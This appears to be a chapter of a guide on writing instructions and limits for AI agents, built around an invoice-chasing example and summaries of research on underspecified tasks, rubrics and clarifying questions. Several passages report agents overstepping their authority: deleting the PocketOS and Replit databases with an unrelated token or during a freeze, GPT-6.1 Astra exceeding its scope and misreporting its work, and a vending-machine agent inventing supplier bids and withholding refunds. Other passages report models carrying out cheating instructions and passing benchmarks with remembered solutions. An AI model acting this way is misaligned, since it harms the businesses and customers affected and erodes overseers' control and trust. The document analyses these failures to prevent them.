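The same problem is more serious for people who run live computer systems, because a command aimed at the wrong database can stop a business from working. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, a test built from 69 routine jobs in running such systems, such as deleting old branches of a program's code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each job is based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

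For each job they wrote 32 instructions, 2,208 in total, keeping the files, the tools and the right action the same. The instructions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The most precise gave the target's full name, while the vaguest used a phrase such as "the old one", which fitted several candidates. Half of the instructions placed the job in a contained area, and the other half on a shared or live system where nobody could undo a mistake.

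Software then compared the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing to the intended target and nothing more. An agent that acted in any other way overstepped by changing the wrong thing, doing something broader or more destructive than necessary, or both. The table combines results for all the models, and its last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

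| Instruction | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Scope too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action at its vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Contained area | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Shared or live system | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

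Some of the fall from 67.9% to 8.6% was inevitable, since an agent that picks one of several candidates can be right only by luck. The more worrying result is that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, when they could have asked which candidate the user meant. Multiplying the columns shows that they overstepped in about 54% of all runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 23% when the instruction named the target.

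The possible damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted or how well. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often as the stakes rose, and they explicitly refused in at most 2.5% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas danger alone does not point to a missing fact. If the same is true of office work, the owner needs to tell an agent what it must not do to her customers, because telling it that they are important will achieve little.

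The models and harnesses differed more in how often they acted than in how well.

| Model and harness | Acted | Asked a question | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
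| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 31.8% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

The paper's abstract presents 55.8–67.8% as the range for all runs, but it covers only those in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes (36.8% of runs) and the most oversteps, because it rarely stopped. A principal who counted only safe successes would therefore choose the agent that overstepped most often.

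The kind of job also affected how often agents exceeded the necessary scope. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs, depending on the type of job, when the job involved a single object, such as one file or one branch. When it involved settings that many parts of a system share, they did so in 60% of runs for traffic routing and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring. The owner's accounts contain similar settings, such as the standard payment terms, where a change affects every customer, whereas a mistake in one reminder affects only one.

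These rates do not predict how often agents would overstep in ordinary use. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and Ji and colleagues turned off human approval of each action. The agents also lacked background that an operator would normally have, and they could be counted as overstepping even when they found a reasonable alternative to the intended action. The comparisons between instructions are more reliable because only the wording changed.

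### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

A similar mistake happened in April 2026 at a real company, with a much larger model and safety rules in place. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

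The agent needed a token to delete the volume. A token is a digital key that lets a program give Railway commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know that it also worked for every other command. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the company's live data. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), it had the same name in the staging and live environments.

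The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored in the same volume. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy, and the next morning rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and he calls this list a confession. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, objects that an agent can't confess to anything and that Crane is shifting the blame for his own decisions. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. It is better evidence of what the rules were, since Crane confirms that they are consistent with Cursor's documented rules and with those his company wrote for the project.

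| Limit | Did the agent have it in writing? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Never guess | Yes | Assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment |
| Never run destructive git commands unless the user asks | Yes, but only for git, a program that tracks versions of code | Deleted a storage volume, which does not involve git |
| Stay within the staging environment | Crane mentions no such rule | Deleted live data |
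| Use only the logins meant for the task | Crane mentions no such rule | Used a token from an unrelated file |

Crane concludes that the agent violated every safety rule it had, but only the first is clearly a written rule that it broke. That rule is hard to follow, because an agent must first notice that it is guessing. The git rule did not cover what happened, although a human engineer would have understood that the reason for it applied even more strongly to a database. Nobody seems to have written down the two limits that would have ruled out the deletion most directly. Ji and colleagues likewise count the case as an underspecified instruction, because the user meant the agent to work only in staging and the instruction did not enforce this. Crane's post does not include the instruction he gave for the task, so the agent may have had a limit he doesn't mention.

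A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent's instructions were. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work needed. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions sent as commands, matching the one already in its dashboard for human users.

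### Limits that agents have but do not keep

A coding agent made by Replit broke a much clearer limit in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. It had also been instructed not to proceed without human approval. The evidence comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies. If these are accurate, the limit covered what the agent did, and clearer wording would not have helped.

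Newer models do not necessarily keep to limits better than older ones. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor, more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

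OpenAI's staff presumably knew how to word limits for their own model, yet they still did not trust it to stay within them. But the press reports do not give failure rates or distinguish written limits from cases where the model should have inferred that it needed permission.

The decision also suggests why the problem may persist. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance this persistence against staying within the permitted scope. Users want an agent that keeps going when something fails, but if a login fails, such an agent may look for another login, as the one at PocketOS did.

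### When a missing limit suits the principal

So far the principal has left out limits by oversight, but she may also gain by leaving one out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a simple game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways.

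| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| They chose past reports for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The 597 participants in the first experiment had to use the method they were given. In the second, which had 801 participants, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. The results among those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one has to spell out the lie, which they could avoid by turning a dial towards profit.

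The 15% figure may overstate people's dishonesty, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and some participants may have turned the dial only slightly. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in their own words instead of using a dial, only about a quarter said they had asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent raters judged that 40% had. In this game, participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. Ordinary language therefore does not seem to encourage dishonesty as much as a dial does, though an instruction that gives only a goal may give people the same excuse as the dial.

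A human subordinate is more likely than an AI agent to refuse an instruction to cheat. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that, in a die game, people carried out 42% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a second game, in which participants could hide income from a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% and 61%. The people who refused gave up a bonus.

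Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a warning would stop the models from cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still cheated in most runs of the die game. The most effective warning, placed at the end of the participant's own instruction, told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances, but even this did not always work. All four models are now old, so the rates may have changed, but the comparison suggests that naming the forbidden act works better than asking for good behaviour in general.

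The owner might find herself in the same position. Suppose she adds "I need this money by Friday, whatever it takes" and does not ask how the agent gets it. The agent could falsely tell customers that her solicitor has started proceedings. She would probably never write "lie to my customers", but she might be glad of the money and avoid reading the emails closely. A limit protects her customers only if she is willing to write it, so a business whose staff delegate to agents has a reason to set some limits for everyone.

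### Writing the limits and enforcing them

The owner can decide what limits to set by going through the agent's tools, which are easier to list than everything that might go wrong. For each tool, she considers the worst thing the agent could do with it. She can then write and enforce the limits in four steps.

1. **Name the exact target.** Ji and colleagues call this the cheapest step a user can take. The owner's accountant keeps a copy of her ledger under almost the same name, so she gives the full name of the one she means.
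2. **List what the agent must never do and what needs her approval.** She should describe actions, not qualities. "Do not mention legal action" is easier to follow and to check than "be careful" or "be fair".
3. **Mark what nobody can undo.** She can delete a bad draft, but she can't take back an email or a promise that a customer has read. These actions need her approval even if the agent usually gets them right.
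4. **Use permissions where a mistake would be serious.** A permission is a setting in the software that determines what the agent is able to do. It still works if the agent overlooks an instruction or misreads it.

Crane draws the same conclusion from his own case, writing that instructions in a system prompt are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system block the most destructive commands or hold them until someone other than the agent confirms them.

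Approval works less well if the agent asks for it constantly. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but people who approve nearly all requests are likely to stop reading them. In slides on coding agents, UT Austin teachers therefore recommend restricting an agent's files, programs and network connections to what the task needs, and requiring approval only for exceptions.

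The owner adds these lines to "Chase the overdue invoices":

> Work only from the ledger called "Sales ledger", not from "Sales ledger (accountant)". Do not change or delete anything in the ledger or the bank records. Save each reminder as a draft. I will send it myself, because I cannot take it back once it is sent. Ask me before you offer instalments, add interest or say that I will stop deliveries. Do not mention legal action, and do not tell a customer anything that my records or instructions do not support. Use only the logins I have given you. If one does not work, stop and tell me.

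She can enforce some of these limits through permissions, but not all of them.

| Limit | How she enforces it |
|---|---|
| Do not send reminders | Give the agent a mailbox login that can save drafts but not send them |
| Do not change or delete records | Give it read-only access to the ledger and the bank records |
| Use only the right ledger | Give it no access to the accountant's copy |
| Use only the logins provided | Keep passwords out of the folders it can open |
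| Do not offer more than 21 days | Check the dates in the drafts |
| Do not make false statements or mention legal action | Read the drafts |

She should test the permissions before the agent starts, since Crane believed his token could only manage web addresses. She can log in as the agent, then try to change a made-up invoice and send an email to herself. If either works, the agent has more access than she intended.

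Restricting the agent's permissions also has drawbacks. If the agent cannot send email, the owner has to send forty reminders herself, and if its login is too narrow, it may not be able to open a record it needs. She could later let it send first reminders for small debts, once she has read enough drafts to know what mistakes it makes. But her email program has no setting that blocks false statements or unfair, rude reminders, so she still has to check the text for those.

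## Saying what counts as good work

When the owner reads two of the agent's draft reminders, she can probably tell within seconds which she would rather send. If someone had asked her beforehand what makes a reminder good, she might have said only that it should be "clear and polite".

### Why quality is easier to recognise than to describe

To describe a good reminder in advance, the owner has to imagine how a letter could go wrong. When she compares two drafts, she can see some of the possible problems and only has to respond to the differences. She may also be relying on tacit knowledge when she judges them.

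*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judgement with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers of three intended levels of quality for each task. On some tasks, the lawyers scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that other legal experts had written for that task. On others, they picked the better answer from each pair they were shown.

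| | Scoring with a rubric | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended order, all lawyers together (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better answer (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap in the top row is so large partly because it combines many judgements, so a slight tendency to favour the better answer adds up. In single comparisons, the worse answer was still picked a third of the time. The rubrics did badly mainly because answers seldom differed on their criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties.

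Part of the lawyers' success may have come from preferring longer answers, since the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer. In legal work, a longer answer may be more thorough, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from the ones the researchers varied, in which case better rubrics would have narrowed the gap. Comparing worked better for less experienced lawyers too. They presumably have less tacit knowledge, so some of the advantage probably comes from comparison being easier.

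### How standards change during grading

People also change their minds about what they want once they see some results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues noticed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) while testing a tool that helps developers check a language model's output. They gave nine developers 100 tweets and a prompt that asked a model to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities. The tool suggested criteria, the developers graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

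The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out many of them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

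A criterion could also hide a disagreement until someone applied it. All the developers wanted outputs without hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked only for the symbol and so suited only the second developer.

The study involved a few experienced developers in sessions of about an hour, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria depended on which outputs the developers saw. Teachers likewise revise their marking schemes when they come across common errors.

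Later studies have followed people for longer. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a model's answers during two weeks of ordinary use and could revise their ratings later. Some did so after running the code, cooking the recipe or trying the idea. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people's ratings of research ideas shifted between two rounds. A system tuned to ratings from one round may therefore seem to improve, or seem not to, because the raters' judgments have changed.

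It isn't always clear whether a changed standard is a better one. The developers who settled for "most" may have realised what they needed, or they may have got used to what the model could do. The study of research ideas used control ideas to separate a change in the raters from a change in the ideas, and the owner can do the same. If she slips two old drafts into each new batch and grades them differently from last time, her standard has changed. She can then ask whether she has learned something about her customers or is tired of correcting the same fault.

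### What happens when the agent aims at a number

The owner could try to avoid all this by giving the agent a target she can check on her bank statement, such as collecting as much money as possible by the end of the month.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied the trouble with tying pay to such targets when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A factory worker paid a fixed sum per item may make more items of lower quality, or take poor care of the machines.

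In a simple version of the model, a human debt collector divides his effort between collecting money and looking after customers. He earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of effort, with a separate rate for each part of the job. How hard he finds the work depends only on his total effort, so he puts everything into whichever part has the higher rate. If his employer can't measure how well he treats customers, it can't pay him a bonus for that, and even a small bonus for collecting leads him to put all his effort there. With no bonus for either part, he has no reason to favour one and can divide his time as his employer asks. A fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus, as long as he will do a reasonable amount of work without one.

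A target in an AI agent's instructions can have the same effect as a bonus, even though the agent earns no bonus and doesn't have to ration its effort in the same way. Here the two aims conflict within a single letter, because a threat that brings in money sooner may also offend the customer, so the agent may not manage both parts as the owner might expect. The following figures are invented.

| Letters | Money collected | Value of custom lost | Result for the owner |
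|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | £80,000 | £50,000 | £30,000 |
| Polite | £65,000 | £5,000 | £60,000 |

An agent that aims only to collect the most money will choose the harsh letters, which bring in £15,000 more but leave the owner £30,000 worse off. She may not find out for months, because the money arrives at once, while offended customers simply stop ordering. She already says in her instruction that she would rather wait than lose a regular customer. But if she adds a monthly target for collections, only that aim will have a number and a deadline, and keeping customers will not.

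She can correct this with a rough estimate of the lost custom. Suppose the agent's score is the money collected minus *k* times the custom lost. The polite letters score higher if 65 − 5*k* is more than 80 − 50*k*, which holds when *k* is above one-third. An estimate that captured only half the value of the lost custom (*k* = 0.5) would therefore still lead to the right letters, although leaving it out entirely (*k* = 0) would not.

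Holmström and Milgrom also describe remedies that do not require measuring everything. An employer can restrict what a worker may do, which is the purpose of limits such as "Do not mention legal action". She can also assign the measurable and unmeasurable parts of a job to different people. The owner could let the agent find overdue invoices, which she can check against her records, and handle the delicate negotiations herself.

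### When an agent meets the target and misses the point

AI researchers use the term specification gaming for meeting a target as written while defeating its purpose. A standard example is OpenAI's boat-racing system, which circled for points instead of finishing the race. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a recent example closer to the owner's problem, in which Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5 run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model ended with an average balance of $11,182, a record for the test, but it also invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

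TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in an earlier run with other models, the instruction was simply to maximise the bank balance at the end of the year. An agent that withholds refunds under that instruction is arguably doing exactly what it was told. Whether it has gamed the target depends on a purpose that the instruction leaves out. The test was a simulation, and TechRepublic cautions that it does not prove the model would treat real customers this way. The test does show that a capable model may not supply the missing standards of fair dealing for itself.

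### How a check can reject correct work

A detailed check can fail in the opposite way, by rejecting work that does what the instruction asked. The best-documented cases are in software, because developers can write tests that a computer runs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removed those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

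OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of them. The share across all 500 problems in the benchmark may be much lower, because the engineers looked only at problems the model had trouble with. But the 82 faulty problems they found already make up 16% of the benchmark.

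The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of doing the job. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", the name the original developers had used. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered something the description had left out. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original developers had fixed three bugs together and the tests checked all three.

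OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while human engineers identified 249. OpenAI has a reason to find fault with such benchmarks, because they lower the scores of models it sells. But *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set in which 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact name the original developers had used.

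The audit of SWE-Bench Pro sorts most of the problems into four types, and the owner could make each of these mistakes when she reads a reminder.

| Fault | In coding | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| The check is too strict | It accepts only one name for a function | She rejects a good reminder because it opens with "Hello" and she writes "Dear" |
| The instruction omits a requirement | The tests cover faults that the description left out | She rejects a reminder for not mentioning an invoice due next week |
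| The check covers too little | An incomplete repair passes | She checks the amount but not whether the customer has already paid |
| The instruction misleads | The description contradicts the tests | She asks for a short letter and then wants the history of the account |

OpenAI traces many of these faults to how the tasks were created. Developers and maintainers had often discussed a change at length before someone wrote tests to confirm that particular change. The test writers already knew the solution. The owner is in the same position if she judges each draft by how closely it resembles the letter she would have written.

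When a test checks for something the task description leaves out, anyone who already knows the answer also has an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

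### Finished work that the user objects to

Even a fair test of the result can miss what the agent did to reach it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, examines "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way that departs from the user's expectations, even if it finishes the task.

The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They gathered 120 descriptions of delegation failures by hand, sorted them into categories and used a language model to find categories they had missed. The model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers left out cases in which an agent couldn't do the task. Their final list has 23 categories in seven groups.

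| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use of time and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| Accuracy of its reports | 17.3% | The agent reports a change that it never made |
| Staying within its authority | 15.7% | The user asks for advice and the agent rewrites the document |
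| Social conduct | 6.8% | The agent gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and booking times |
| Meeting a measure without serving its purpose | 1.9% | The agent marks support requests as resolved before customers confirm it |

These shares reflect what people chose to post about, mostly in coding communities, so they do not show how often each failure happens. The model also missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample.

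Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. The researchers then showed each participant descriptions and short stories of five kinds of failure. Every kind had happened to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Some may have recognised a story that only roughly resembled their own experience. Still, the owner will probably think of more objections while reading bad drafts than while trying to list them from memory.

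Participants also tended to expect that the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control or taking an important step without asking, would be the hardest to notice. They were often guessing about failures they had not experienced, and people who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and usually easier to spot. But some failures don't show up in the agent's own account of its work. After one such failure, a participant stopped trusting the agent's summaries and started looking at the changes to the code. The owner can do the same by asking to see the records behind each draft.

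### How well rubrics capture an expert's judgement

Rubrics have performed better in some other studies than the lawyers' rubrics did. In *iRULER* (2026), a language model and two experienced English tutors graded the same essays. The model's total scores agreed with the tutors' at 0.88 when it had a rubric and 0.76 when it didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on individual criteria was lower, between 0.53 and 0.73. *ResearchQA* (2025) found that rubrics also helped models predict which of two answers to a research question an expert would prefer. Both studies tested whether a rubric brings a model closer to experts, whereas the lawyers were already experts and may have lost something by following a list.

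A more detailed rubric isn't always better. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that splitting one overall judgement into several scores did not reliably bring models closer to people. In one set of tests, it reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.54 to 0.17. Part of the problem may be how the scores are added up. If ten criteria count equally, a reminder that meets nine but insults the customer scores 90%, which is too high.

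A grader may need the facts most of all. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), models marked exam answers as consistently with only the official answer as with the full rubric. When they didn't have the official answer, they gave higher marks, and their grading broke down on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A reminder has no official answer, but some of its facts serve the same purpose. A checker who didn't know about Marsh Joinery's extra time could approve a well-worded reminder that should never have gone out.

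### Writing a rubric from graded drafts

The evidence favours starting with drafts and writing the criteria afterwards. The drafts show the owner the mistakes that this particular agent makes, which an interview with an expert about a past case would not.

1. Ask the agent for about ten drafts to different kinds of customer. Grade each one as good or bad and write down a reason. One developer in the study by Shankar and colleagues thought that people should look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.
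2. Compare the good drafts with the bad ones. As *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) explains, useful criteria are those that drafts with the same grade share and that separate them from the rest. Write these as a short rubric.
3. Check that the agent could know each requirement from its instructions or the files it can open.
4. Ask for fresh drafts and grade them without looking at the rubric. Have someone else apply the rubric to the same drafts.
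5. Look at each disagreement, change the rubric or the grade, and test again on new drafts.

Suppose the owner's first rubric requires the invoice number, the amount, the due date and no more than 100 words. She grades ten new drafts, and her assistant applies the rubric to the same ten.

| | Passes the rubric | Fails the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The owner would send it | 6 | 1 |
| The owner would not send it | 2 | 1 |

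The rubric rejects only one of the three drafts she dislikes, and also one of the seven she likes. The two bad drafts that passed both hinted that the customer's bookkeeper had made a mistake, which she had never thought to forbid. The good draft that failed was too long only because it listed five invoices. So she adds a criterion and changes another, as the developers did.

She then adds the revised rubric to "Chase the overdue invoices":

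> A good reminder gives the number, amount and due date of every overdue invoice. It does not suggest that anyone has made a mistake. It is no longer than 100 words, not counting the list of invoices. Check each draft against these points and rewrite it if it fails. If a draft meets them all but still seems wrong for the customer, tell me why. Beside each draft, copy the ledger and bank entries you relied on. Do not judge your work by the amount of money collected.

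Because the agent can see the rubric, it won't fail a requirement that nobody told it about. But it can write only to satisfy the rubric, and produce reminders that meet every point and still sound cold. Before looking at the rubric, the owner should therefore read some drafts in full and decide whether she would send them.

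## Having the agent ask when instructions are unclear

However carefully the owner writes her instructions, the agent will meet something they do not cover. It can then guess, search her records or ask her. Asking interrupts her, so the agent should ask only when guessing would probably cause her more trouble than the interruption.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss from stopping to ask. The expected loss is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by the loss the mistake would cause. Suppose the owner had not said which of two ledgers to use, that drafting reminders from the wrong one would waste 60 minutes, and that asking would take 5. The agent should then ask if its chance of choosing the wrong ledger is more than 1 in 12.

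| Situation | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has little to go on | 30% | 60 minutes | 18 minutes | Ask |
| The file names make the answer fairly clear | 5% | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Proceed |
| The names are clear, but the agent sends the reminders itself | 5% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | Ask |
| The agent has little to go on, but she would spot the mistake in the first draft | 30% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Proceed |

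When a mistake would waste 60 minutes, the agent should ask if the chance of error is above about 8%. In the third row, the threshold falls below 1% because nobody can recall a sent email, and a mistake means ten hours of apologies and lost orders. The calculation also assumes that her answer removes all doubt. If a vague question lowered the chance of a 60-minute mistake only from 30% to 25%, asking it would take 5 minutes and save an average of 3.

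Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this calculation into an assistant. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weighs how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much that answer would improve the assistant's next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. In a test with household tasks and simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that a question would add nothing, as in the table's last row. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, report that a similar method matched or beat the best hand-tuned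 rules in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

The agent can also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that does not know whether the records contain what it needs. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they do, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the fourth has only an 8% chance, so the agent should soon stop searching and ask. An agent with other work to do may gain by asking earlier, because it can draft reminders to other customers while it waits.

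Wang and colleagues also count the burden of notifying a person separately from that of answering. If the interruption takes 3 of the owner's 5 minutes and the answer takes 2, a second question in the same message adds only 2 minutes. Even the 5% doubt about the ledger is then worth including, because its expected loss of 3 minutes exceeds those 2 minutes.

All these calculations depend on the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. An agent that is 95% sure when it should be 70% sure will proceed when it ought to ask.

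### How much performance questions recover

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) measures how much worse agents perform when an instruction has a gap, and how much they recover by asking. The researchers took long tasks from three existing benchmarks and had a language model split each task's instructions into pieces, such as the deliverable, a threshold or the location of a file. The model scored how much the task depended on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces, favouring those that were important and hard to guess, and ran agents several times to see whether they failed, gave varying results or reliably filled the gap. They kept 285 incomplete versions.

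In some runs, agents could question a language model that played the user. This model had access to the deleted pieces and answered only questions about them. The table gives results for four models on 100 tasks that involve using software tools. A model succeeded on a task if at least one of its three attempts did.

| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
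|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The drops in success are larger than an ordinary omission would cause, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could already do, and half of the incomplete versions were ones that agents had always failed. On simulated office work, where agents often failed even with full instructions, asking questions raised success by only four to seven points.

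Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when its instructions said the user was busy. When they described the user as sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Fewer than half as many questions produced about two-thirds of the benefit, which suggests that the agent dropped many of the less useful ones.

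Newer models still perform much worse when information is missing. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000 on the freelance platform Upwork. Each agent first questioned a simulated client, with no limit on length, and then built the software without further help.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
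|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

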